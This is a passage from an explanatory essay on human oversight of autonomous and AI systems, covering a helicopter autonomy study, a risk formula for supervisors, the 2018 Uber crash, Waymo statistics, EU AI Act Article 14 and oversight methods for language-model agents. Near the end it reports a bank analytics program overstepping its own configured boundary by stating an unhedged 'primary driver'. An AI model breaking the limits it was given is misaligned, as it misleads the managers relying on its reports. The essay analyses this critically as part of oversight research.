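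Most of the new software requirements came from such gaps, and in most of these gaps the software lacked data. This was one of the study's most useful results because engineers can close such a gap before the flight, for example by sending the positioning data to the camera software.

Wireless interference revealed a third gap. During operations, other wireless devices nearby interfered with the helicopter's communications. The team considered four responses:

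- return to remote control by a human pilot;
- accept the risk;
- forbid the use of the wireless channel in crowded environments;
- switch to another means of communication.

Switching was the best solution, but it needed hardware and software that the project did not yet have. Lutz and colleagues call this a lack of availability. They noted on each affected countermeasure whether the part it depended on had been installed. A missing part is strictly also a lack of monitorability or controllability, since no installed agent can observe or control what the goal requires. The separate label is still useful because the team needs only a temporary countermeasure and a reminder to replace it when the part arrives, rather than a redesign.

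The temporary countermeasure, returning control to a person, had its own obstacles. The pilot's remote control also used radio, so strong interference might have affected both links, even though the remote control had a separate receiver. A pilot also had to be within range and ready to fly.

### What the software gained and what it added

Agent substitution can move a task from a person to software or from software to a person. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's examples, a program takes over checking that a journal review does not contain the reviewer's name, and the person who calls a meeting, instead of the scheduling software, asks participants for suitable dates. On the helicopter, agent substitution was the tactic that most often applied to handling failures, and it usually moved the task to onboard software because people on the ground sometimes could not react fast enough or were unavailable.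 *Contingency Software in Autonomous Systems*, a NASA briefing by Lutz and Patterson-Hines (2006), also gives faster response as an advantage of contingency software.

"Most often" is the team's judgement, and the study doesn't include a count. The project aimed to increase autonomy, so its engineers were likely to find uses for this tactic. Still, the argument about speed holds for any failure that develops faster than a person can respond.

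Each new capability also brought new ways to fail. When the project added a laser, the engineers had to work out how it could fail and whether the ground crew or the onboard software would detect the failure. Some new parts needed calibration before use. Features also began to depend on each other and compete for resources. The distance calculation, for instance, relied on the quality of the colour images.

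Existing countermeasures could also stop working. Once the helicopter could pivot around a target by itself, the team had to check that the response to a lost radio link was still valid during that manoeuvre. They also expected future conflicts between commands from the onboard software, the ground software and the remote pilot, although this was not yet a problem.

Unexpectedly, the project sometimes reduced the helicopter's autonomy. For a demonstration or a test of a new part, the engineers disabled some automatic features and returned control to people on the ground. They often cut features from the current software instead of restoring an older version that had already flown. This produced a new combination of features, so the team had to verify again that it handled the known obstacles. Giving a task back to a person therefore also changes the goal model and needs its own analysis.

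In the flight-test paper by Whalley and colleagues, five people and a planning algorithm each decided in which order, and how often, the helicopter should visit a set of surveillance targets. The maps covered 243 types of mission. With 16 targets spread over long distances, the people's plans scored about 7% better on average than the algorithm's. Over shorter distances, the averages were within about 2% of each other. The people had no time limit and apparently found the work dull, so the comparison does not show how well they would plan during a real flight. The project team concluded that an operator should be able to adjust the software's plan, and wanted the software to identify the missions in which it should request help.

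### How far the results carry over

The study by Lutz and colleagues covers one project and two of its subsystems. It reports no accident rate before or after the changes, so it can't show whether the helicopter became safer as people did less. The team tested some of the new requirements on the helicopter while it was on the ground with its systems running. They simulated faults, for example by covering a lens by hand to produce a black image, and confirmed that the software could detect them and respond. This simple check found no further problems, but it used only obstacles that the team already knew about.

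The joint project continued for many years. In their 2024 retrospective, *Autonomous Rotorcraft Project*, Whalley, Waldman and colleagues list progress in avoiding obstacles in real time, in identifying safe landing zones, and in the interfaces between pilots and autonomous functions. Gregory (2025), of NASA's Langley Research Center, still considers perception in all weathers one of the main challenges for autonomous flight.

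The helicopter study is also hardest to apply to newer systems in the area of perception, because most of the helicopter's software was not learned from data. Its main planner chose actions partly from a library of human-written procedures, and its route planner used conventional algorithms. Engineers could therefore list what each program read and changed, and compare this with what its goals required.

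For a learned component, the same comparison is not enough. Engineers can confirm that a pedestrian detector receives the camera image, just as they could confirm that the helicopter's camera software received positioning data. But the variable in the goal is "a child is in the road", and the detector monitors it only if it has learned to recognise children.

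## Does less human intervention raise risk?

The helicopter project does not settle whether a system becomes more dangerous as people do less. Several authors argue that it does. Paul Lukowicz, of the German research centre DFKI, said in a 2023 television interview that it is "always problematic" if people can neither review what AI does nor intervene in it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) quotes him and argues that people can keep control of a system only if they can review what it does.

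Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue more specifically that an opaque model can behave in ways its users could not have predicted. A person who decides what happens next can still limit the damage, but autonomy removes this opportunity. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, similarly argue, as systems engineers, that an autonomous system's behaviour becomes less certain as its task becomes wider and more variable.

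Within requirements engineering, *Navigating the Human-oversight Dilemma in AI-based Systems* (2025) is more cautious. It treats full automation and human oversight as a trade-off and looks for the conditions in which intervention does the most good. Knowing those conditions would help an engineer decide where to put a person, which the claim that less intervention always raises risk does not. The paper reports research in progress, and nobody has yet evaluated its methods in the field.

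### What the claim assumes

Wood and Rebera illustrate the claim with a security service whose trained model flags possible threats. The model flags an unarmed person for reasons that no user could have foreseen. A staff member watches the footage, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same model controlled a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, the error could kill someone. The weapon might also be out of radio range, so nobody could stop the attack once it began.

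The conclusion that the weapon is riskier depends on five premises:

1. The model sometimes makes harmful errors.
2. A person would notice some of these errors in time.
3. The person's intervention would work.
4. The person would not cause as much harm as they prevent.
5. Nothing equally effective takes the person's place.

All five are plausible in this example, largely because of how the job is set up. The member of staff has time to watch the footage, which is evidence independent of the model's output. Someone who saw only the word "armed" on a screen could not notice the error. Wood and Rebera themselves warn that a person with the formal power to intervene may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, may be too slow (as any human is in high-frequency trading) or may trust the machine too much.

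### Weighing the harm a person prevents against the harm they cause

A simple formula combines the first four premises. It uses four probabilities:

- **q:** the model makes an error that will cause harm unless someone stops it.
- **d:** the person notices such an error in time.
- **r:** having noticed it, the person corrects it successfully.
- **f:** the person intervenes when the model was right, and causes harm by doing so.

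Without the person, the probability of harm per action is q. With the person, it is

q(1 − dr) + (1 − q)f

The first term covers the model's errors that the person fails to stop. The second covers correct actions that the person spoils.

Suppose the model errs in 1% of actions, the person notices 60% of the errors, and 80% of the corrections work. The person then stops 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the errors, which leaves errors in 0.52% of actions. If the person also spoils 1 in 1,000 correct actions, the total rises by about 0.10% to 0.62%, so removing the person raises the risk to 1%. But if the person spoils 1 in 100 correct actions, the total is 1.51%, and removing the person lowers the risk to 1%.

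The person reduces risk only if

qdr > (1 − q)f

With these figures, f must stay below about 0.48%, or 1 correct action in 206. Solving for d instead shows that, at the lower rate of wrong interventions, the person is useful if they notice more than about 12% of the errors. At the higher rate, the person would not be useful even if they noticed every error, because d would have to exceed 1. Correct actions are 99 times as common as errors here, so a small tendency to interfere can outweigh a good record of catching mistakes.

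*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses four indicators to judge whether people can intervene in time: the delay before an output takes effect, how observable the system is, how much attention people pay to it, and whether they can correct a malfunction. These correspond to d and r but not to f, so an engineer who used only these indicators would account for the problems a supervisor prevents but not the ones they cause.

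The formula also treats all harms as equal. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) assesses the consequences of a wrong decision by their severity, their probability and whether anyone can detect the error before it does harm. Severity can change the answer, because a driver who corrects many small steering errors but misses the one child in the road has a high d and has failed at the most important task. Engineers should therefore apply the formula separately to each serious kind of harm.

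The number of actions matters too, because a company that no longer has to pay a supervisor for each action can afford more of them. At a harm rate of 0.62%, 1,000 supervised actions cause about 6 harms. At 1%, 10,000 unsupervised actions cause 100. Most of this increase comes from the tenfold growth in volume, since the harm per action rises by a factor of only 1.6. Even at a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 unsupervised actions would cause 10 harms, more than the 6 under supervision. But the machine would still have prevented harm if people would otherwise have carried out the other 9,000 actions and made more mistakes.

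### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Evidence about automation often answers a different question from the one the claim raises. Suppose that a person working alone causes harm in 2% of actions, and take the other figures from the example with few wrong interventions:

| Comparison | Decision it informs | Harm per action |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone and supervised machine | Whether to give the person a machine | 2% and 0.62% |
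| Supervised and unsupervised machine | Whether to remove the supervisor | 0.62% and 1% |
| Person alone and unsupervised machine | Whether the machine should replace the person | 2% and 1% |

The claim that less human intervention raises risk is a comparison between a supervised machine and an unsupervised one. With these figures it is true, even though the unsupervised machine is twice as safe as a person. A study showing that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers therefore does not refute the claim. A study showing that drivers with automatic brakes crash less often than drivers without them does not confirm it either, because both groups have a driver.

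### Better models leave less for a supervisor to do

The easiest premise to accept is that models make harmful errors, and Bennaceur and colleagues expect failures from learned components. But the size of q matters more than the fact that it is above zero.

If engineers reduce the model's error rate from 1% to 0.1% and the supervisor stays the same, the harm with supervision is 0.1% × 0.52 plus about 0.1%, or 0.15%. Without supervision it is 0.1%. Supervision reduced harm when the error rate was 1%, but now increases it because the supervisor has a tenth as many errors to catch and about as many correct actions to spoil. In practice the supervisor changes too, and much of the research on automation suggests that people get worse at supervising as the machine gets better.

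*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, is the classic statement of this problem. Designers often automate because they regard operators as unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks that they could not automate, usually including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge's central irony is that automating a process gives people a task that only someone already controlling it could do well.

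Watching an automated system is difficult because so little happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on an almost unchanging source of information for more than about half an hour. The usual remedy is an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Another remedy is to make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking in what they mean.

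If a company installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, even an operator who never gets bored cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" where human judgement was inadequate in the first place. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously.

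Taking over has its own problems, which affect both r and f. An operator who has only watched a process for months loses the fine timing needed to control it, and may make it swing back and forth instead of settling it. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Before automation, some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over in a few seconds can't do this, although the situation is probably more unusual than anything in normal operation.

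Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and gives no values for d or r. Later experiments mostly support its argument. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance while the machine worked, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the machine failed. These problems seemed most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. The results give reason to expect a good model's supervisor to have a low d and r. They do not show that the supervised system as a whole is less safe, because failures also become rarer.

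As remedies, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator, and notes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because people so rarely have to intervene. But a simulator cannot teach the response to a fault that nobody knows about, so training has to cover general strategies. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the idea of irony to such remedies, arguing that training, procedures, design and automation can each worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

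### A supervisor who was not watching

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a human supervisor in the driving seat. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives unusually detailed evidence about what that supervisor could have done and did do. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent American agency.)

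Uber's engineers relied on the operator in emergencies. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so when the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. The operator was supposed to recognise the danger and take over during that second, but the car gave no alert. After that, the car would apply the permitted level of braking if this could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down only gradually.

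| Time | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds before impact | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds before | Radar detects the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds before | Software detects an emergency and suppresses braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 second before | Braking still suppressed | Looks back at the road |
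| 0.2 seconds before | Alarm sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds before | Travels at 39 mph | Begins to steer |
| 0.7 seconds after | Slows to 37 mph | Brakes |

An attentive driver would have had enough time to stop. The pedestrian was in clear view from the moment the radar detected her, about 350 feet ahead of the car. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road, which would stop it from 44 mph in about 70 feet. Even a driver who took three seconds to react would have travelled only about 195 feet before braking, and so would have stopped within about 265 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

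The operator looked down towards the console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Records show that an account belonging to the operator was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The operator told investigators that the phone was in a bag and that the car's display had needed attention, but the display recorded no interaction at the time. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

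It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The operator had completed this test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that people would not monitor such a machine effectively. Uber had cameras inside its cars but checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

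Another event on the same trip suggests that the operator could take over when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned that its software was disengaging, and the operator took manual control three seconds later. In the emergency, however, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber expected the operator to recognise the hazard and intervene, but designed the car in a way that made this hard.

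A single crash is weak evidence of how often supervisors fail. Removing this operator would hardly have changed the outcome, but other operators may have prevented collisions, and a list of crashes would not include those. Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. A crash count would include that collision, even though the intervention may have prevented a worse one.

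The crash exposes a weakness in the formula, which uses the same error rate q with or without a supervisor. Uber's engineers allowed their software to withhold emergency braking because they expected someone to be there. If relying on a supervisor leads designers to accept an error rate of 2% instead of 1%, the harm with supervision rises from 0.62% to 1.14%. The supervised machine is then more dangerous than an unsupervised one with a 1% error rate, even though the supervisor still stops almost half of its errors and rarely interferes wrongly.

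### When people overrule a machine that is right

Wrong interventions get less attention than missed errors. In an invented example from Larwood and colleagues, an air traffic control program recommends where to fit an aircraft that needs an unplanned landing into the sequence of arrivals, and the controller either accepts the recommendation or uses a different plan. If the controller cannot understand the program's reasons, or the recommendation keeps changing, the controller may start to ignore the program, which Larwood and colleagues call disuse, or follow it without understanding it, which they call misuse.

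In the formula, disuse raises f, because the controller rejects good recommendations, and misuse lowers d, because the controller accepts bad ones. Both can result from the same fault in the program, which Larwood and colleagues trace to data at the edge of the system's design domain or to outputs that change greatly after a small change in the input. They suggest training that gives operators a realistic degree of trust in the system, and monitoring for unusual patterns in what operators accept. Their example also shows that a person alone is an imperfect benchmark, since it is based on a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it declared a fuel emergency.

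The broadest measurements of people working with AI come from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to lose performance in decision-making tasks, and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something.

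These results support the claim in some tasks and contradict it in others. If adding a person to a superior AI makes the results worse, people must be spoiling correct outputs more often than they repair wrong ones, so qdr < (1 − q)f. This finding cannot be applied directly to a safety driver, because the experiments measured task performance rather than harm, and because someone who makes every final decision has far more opportunities to overrule a correct output than someone who acts only in an emergency.

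Advocates of human involvement seldom have figures for f. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue that developers should build systems in which people work with AI before they pursue fully autonomous ones. They say that people can correct fabricated statements as they appear, clarify vague instructions and take responsibility for the result. But they acknowledge that different people get different outcomes from the same system, and that researchers often evaluate the AI much more thoroughly than the person, so it can be unclear which of the two is limiting their joint performance. Some studies replace the person with a language model that imitates one, which often lacks the variability of real people. Zou and colleagues make a reasonable case that people could reduce errors, but by their own account there is little evidence about how much harm or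 delay people add.

### What takes the person's place

Removing a person adds less risk if something else catches the errors that person would have caught. The Volvo that Uber converted had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

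Volvo simulated how its system would have performed in Tempe, with 20 variations in the pedestrian's speed and direction. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked at a steady speed in a straight line, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. Real automatic brakes do worse in some conditions, as the later tests with reflective clothing showed. Still, the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber later made Volvo's system available alongside its own.

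Like a human supervisor, a safeguard stops some errors and interferes with some correct actions. Suppose a safeguard stops 70% of the model's errors and spoils 1 in 1,000 correct actions. If the model's error rate is still 1%, harm falls to about 0.40%, compared with 0.62% under the human supervisor, so replacing the supervisor with this safeguard lowers the risk.

Engineers could also keep both the person and the safeguard. If the person still stopped 48% of the errors that the safeguard lets through, harm would fall further, to about 0.35%. But those errors are rarer and may be harder to recognise. If the person stopped only 24% of them, harm would be 0.43%, slightly worse than with the safeguard alone. So whether less human intervention raises risk can depend on what else is in the system.

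Bainbridge argues that a process that can go badly wrong within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Bainbridge also recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Systems such as aircraft are more difficult because nobody can simply switch them off in mid-air.

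Wood and Rebera doubt that a machine can take over everything a supervisor does. They argue that experienced people respond to features of a situation that nobody can write down as rules, and that if anyone could write these abilities down, developers would probably already have programmed them. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier and still miss a reason not to attack. This is a good argument for keeping a person involved where the goal itself requires moral judgement. It is weaker for a task such as braking for a pedestrian, because a learned component does not need written rules and engineers can measure whether it notices more dangers than a driver does.

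### What driverless taxis can show

Driverless taxis provide some of the best data on machines without a person at the controls. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the miles Waymo's taxis had driven with nobody behind the wheel up to January 2025. It compares the taxis' crashes, taken from mandatory reports to the American road safety regulator, with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched by location, road type and vehicle type.

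The taxis had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Crashes that injured pedestrians and cyclists were also significantly less frequent, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent.

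An earlier study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), used insurance claims instead. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, relative to human drivers in the same areas. Insurance claims reflect who was held liable, so this comparison gives less weight to crashes that other drivers caused. The agreement between two kinds of record is reassuring, although Waymo's researchers took part in both studies.

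Neither study covered enough miles to compare death rates. American drivers average a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, or about 0.6 in 56.7 million miles. After n miles without a fatal accident, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, so the taxis would have needed about 300 million such miles to show that their rate was no higher than that average. The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the studies do not show how the taxis compare with sober, attentive drivers.

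The Waymo studies compare a human driving alone with a machine driving unsupervised. They are strong evidence that replacing an average driver with this system, on these roads, reduced injuries, but they do not show whether a safety driver in the same taxis would have prevented some of the remaining crashes or caused new ones. Comparing Waymo's earlier test drives with its driverless ones would not settle this, because a company normally removes the safety driver after the software has improved, so the drives differ in more than the presence of a safety driver. A fair test would randomly assign safety drivers to some of the taxis, with the same software on the same streets.

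The taxis also still involve some human intervention. In a confusing situation, a car can request advice from a person at a remote centre. Waymo removed the person who has to notice a danger within a second or two but kept people for problems that can wait while the car stands still. Bainbridge's account of what people do well and badly supports this division.

### When the claim holds

Removing a person raises the risk of harm if that person prevents more harm than they cause and nothing else in the system would prevent it as well. These conditions are most likely to hold when an error takes minutes or hours to have an effect, the person has evidence that does not come from the model, and they can intervene safely, for example by postponing a payment or asking for another scan. They are also more likely to hold if the person practises the task regularly and is better than the model at recognising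 at least some of its errors.

Reducing human intervention probably does not raise risk where the model is more accurate than the person and the person can freely overrule it, or where an automatic safeguard reacts faster than any human. When errors are very rare and leave only seconds to respond, a supervisor may have little effect on risk. The greater danger in that case is that designers rely on the supervisor and leave out a safeguard, as Uber did.

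A learned component makes these conditions harder to check, because nobody knows in advance which situations will cause its errors. This is a reason to keep a person involved who might recognise something the tests missed, though the person may miss it too. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the camera may also hide the pedestrian from the driver, so a value of d measured in clear weather would be too high for the conditions in which the driver's intervention is needed.

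Engineers can measure d, r and f in trials, but this takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that f is below the break-even value of 0.48%, they need about 620 correct actions with no wrong interventions. To measure d at an error rate of 1%, they need about 10,000 actions to see 100 errors. If the person notices 60 of these errors, the margin of error for d is still about 10 percentage points.

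Engineers could save time by planting errors in one action out of five, but a person who expects errors that often will watch more closely than one who sees a mistake once a month, so the trial would overestimate d. If a realistic trial is too expensive, engineers can work backwards instead. In the example with few wrong interventions, they only have to judge whether the supervisor would notice more than 12% of the errors after months with almost no errors.

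## Requirements for supervising generative models and software agents

A goal model assigns a goal to the person who supervises an AI model, as it does to any other agent, and that person can fail to meet it. Uber's engineers expected the operator of their test car to watch the road and take over in an emergency. They could have negated this expectation and looked for causes, as they would for a sensor. For example, the operator might be looking down, or might be watching the road but get no alert in time. Engineers therefore need to analyse the obstacles to "a person checks the output" before they can rely on it as a countermeasure.

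The output of generative models is especially hard to check. For example, a contract clause with a serious legal flaw can read as smoothly as a sound one.

### Deriving oversight requirements for a contract assistant

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for deriving oversight requirements. The method is meant to close responsibility gaps, situations in which nobody can properly answer for what a system did. The paper's example is a law firm's AI assistant that reads draft contracts, flags risky clauses and proposes revisions. A paralegal reviews the proposals, and a senior lawyer oversees the process.

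Analysts first rate, as high or low, how often people can intervene while the software works and how much of its reasoning they can see. The contract assistant is low on both. Analysts then classify each person by authority and type of involvement, which gives five common roles, from an operator who steers the model directly to an auditor who examines records afterwards. The paralegal is a reviewer and the senior lawyer is a coordinator. A ready-made table lists a likely gap for each of the 20 combinations of software type and role. For software like the contract assistant, it lists that a reviewer may have to approve results without the authority to change them, and that a coordinator may be one of several people who share responsibility while none clearly accepts it.

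With these warnings in mind, the analysts go through five steps of goal modelling:

1. **Identify the main goal.** People review and approve the model's revisions on the basis of transparent and traceable evidence.
2. **Divide it into narrower goals.** One is to check that each revision is accurate, relevant and legally sound before approval. The other is to provide an explanation, a confidence indicator and source references for each clause.
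3. **Assign responsibility.** The paralegal gets the first goal and the assistant itself gets the second.
4. **Find obstacles.** The paralegal cannot see the model's reasoning and may approve a revision that nobody can fully justify. The assistant may have no mechanism for tracking its evidence.
5. **Derive requirements.** Each obstacle leads to one commitment for the software and one for a person.

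| Obstacle | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| The paralegal cannot see the reasoning | Show sources, confidence and a short summary of the reasoning for each revision | The paralegal confirms that the evidence supports each revision before approving it |
| The assistant does not track its evidence | Keep detailed logs of reasoning steps and sources | The senior lawyer audits the logs periodically |

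Mao and colleagues call all four commitments requirements, but a goal modeller would call the two in the last column expectations. Pairing these expectations with software requirements is the most useful part of the method, because a paralegal cannot check evidence that the software does not show, and a list of sources does not help unless someone is responsible for reading them.

However, the example ends one round of analysis too early, because the analysts do not look for obstacles to these four commitments. A paralegal who has approved 300 sound revisions may stop opening the sources. The assistant may cite a real precedent that does not support its revision. The summary of its reasoning may also be wrong, because the same model writes it. A periodic audit may reveal the error only after the client has signed.

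The example also doesn't quite match the method's table. The table's warning applies to reviewers who cannot modify results, but the paralegal in the example can. The senior lawyer, whose responsibility was unclear, has no goal in the second and third steps. The lawyer's duty to audit appears only at the end, so the analysts never look for what could prevent it.

To evaluate the method, Mao and colleagues asked 24 people, 17 of them computer science students, to analyse two hospital scenarios. Everyone used ordinary goal modelling for their first scenario and the new method for their second. Two experts, who did not know which method had produced which requirements, rated the results from 1 to 5. Average scores rose from 3.67 to 4.46 both for consistency and for how clearly the documents linked roles, gaps and requirements. Completeness barely changed, from 3.63 to 3.67, and overall quality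 rose from 3.71 to 3.88.

The new method seems to produce better-organised requirements, but few that analysts would otherwise have missed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since participants always used the new method second. They also preferred it, but they were asked whether they agreed or disagreed that it was better, which is a leading question. Nobody tested whether a paralegal working under such requirements would catch more bad clauses.

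### What Article 14 demands

The EU's AI Act, which sets rules according to the risk a system poses, will also make human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including some recruitment software. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and the oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation that uses it to take, or both.

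The article lists five things that the people in charge must be able to do. Engineers can treat each as a goal and look for obstacles. The obstacles below are invented for a program that ranks job applicants:

| The person must be able to | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | The manual does not mention that the provider tested it only on graduates |
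| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | After months of sensible rankings, the recruiter stops reading applications |
| Interpret its output correctly | The recruiter reads a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of doing well in the job |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Managers demand a written justification for every override |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | Stopping it halfway leaves some applicants with rejections that nobody has checked |

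A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The second check may add little if both people misread the same blurred image.

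Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but sets no minimum for how often they must notice an error. In obstacle analysis, this is a goal without a required degree of satisfaction. A provider could supply a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a working stop button, and the recruiter might still miss most bad rankings. Engineers who want to know whether the oversight works have to set a target for how often errors are noticed and measure it themselves.

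These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), postponed both dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The first of these standards, on quality management, appeared that month, and the rest were still in development.

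### Do software agents need a different method?

The contract assistant makes proposals, and a person decides what to do with them. A software agent takes actions itself, so its supervisor may discover a mistake only after it has caused damage. One example is an agent that reads a company's invoices, compares them with its purchase orders and pays them.

In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026), of the Chinese technology company Tencent, doubt that existing goal methods suit programs built on language models. They make three objections. First, goal methods assume that agents behave consistently, but these programs are probabilistic. Second, goal methods treat obstacles as exceptions, but these programs need statements of what they must not do as primary constraints. Third, goal methods produce specifications for code, but developers configure these programs with prompts (written instructions to the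 model).

The objection about prohibitions overlooks Avoid goals, which state that something bad must never happen. The invoice system could have this goal at the very top of its model:

Paid ⇒ Owed

A prohibition on paying anything the company doesn't owe can be written as the goal that, at every moment, if the company pays an invoice, it owes the money. This goal has the same status as the goal of paying suppliers on time. Engineers can break it down, assign its parts and look for obstacles to each.

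Later work by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde answers the objection about consistency, which applies to the strict definition of an obstacle as a condition that guarantees failure. Their method lets engineers assign a probability to each obstacle. If the software agent pays an invoice twice in 1 run out of 1,000, engineers can enter 0.001 for that obstacle and calculate the effect on the top goal.

Even so, Yu and Zhao have identified a real weakness. Letier and van Lamsweerde's conditions for assigning a goal concern what an agent can monitor and control. The invoice program can read the orders and control the payments, so it could meet a goal of paying only invoices that match an order. But the conditions don't show that the trained model inside it will do so every time, and only tests can provide evidence of that. An engineer who writes "never pay an invoice without an order" in a prompt makes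 the obstacle less likely by an unknown amount but does not rule it out.

4D-ARE has the same weakness because it also relies on the prompt. Analysts interview experts about the outcomes they track and what causes them, decide what the program may interpret or recommend, add a final layer of boundaries, and compile everything into a prompt. Obstacles become statements of what the program must not do. This works for an obstacle such as "the program invents a figure", but many obstacles are not actions of the program. A prompt cannot stop a supplier from sending a forged invoice, so engineers need other countermeasures.

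Yu and Zhao tried the 4D-ARE method at a commercial bank, with a program that helps managers review the performance of more than 200 customer advisers. The program's boundaries include never making recommendations about promotion or pay, never inventing data, and using cautious words such as "suggests" or "may reflect". When a manager asks why one region is growing too slowly, a program with only general instructions lists some figures, while the program with the 4D-ARE prompt connects the shortfall to infrequent customer visits, too few marketing campaigns and new competitors.

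The second answer is more helpful, but it calls the infrequent visits the "primary driver" without the required caution. Yu and Zhao constructed the figures and examples for demonstration, so these do not show how often the program breaks its rules. Still, the answer they chose to illustrate the method crosses one of its own boundaries. A sentence in a prompt is a weak way to enforce an important prohibition. If a payment service written in ordinary code enforces it instead, the prohibition no longer depends on how the model interprets the prompt.

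### When a software agent may resolve an obstacle itself

Some obstacles are harmless enough for the software agent to handle alone. If a supplier's website is down, the agent can try again an hour later. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) proposes a mechanism that determines when a software agent may continue, when it must act more cautiously and when it must hand over to a person. Engineers set the limits in advance rather than leaving them to the model during operation.

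The mechanism uses two signals. Surprise is a yes-or-no flag that is set when an observation differs by more than a chosen margin from every outcome in the goal model. Regret is supposed to reflect whether another available action would have been better. The paper illustrates it with a program that looks after an elderly person and sends reminders, for example about medication. With the default settings, the regret index is

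DRI = min(1, P × S / T)

where

P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n)

S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A

P grows with n, the number of recent prompts the program has sent. S combines the person's response time relative to the expected time (L), the share of prompts they refuse (R) and the share they abandon (A). T, the remaining trust, starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by 1 − 0.05 × DRI after each action.

| Regret index | Surprise | What the software agent may do |
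|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | No | Continue, or record an anomaly |
| Below 0.6 | Yes | Act more cautiously, request more information or notify a person without waiting for a reply |
| From 0.6 to below 0.8 | Yes or no | Interrupt what it is doing or switch to a safe mode |
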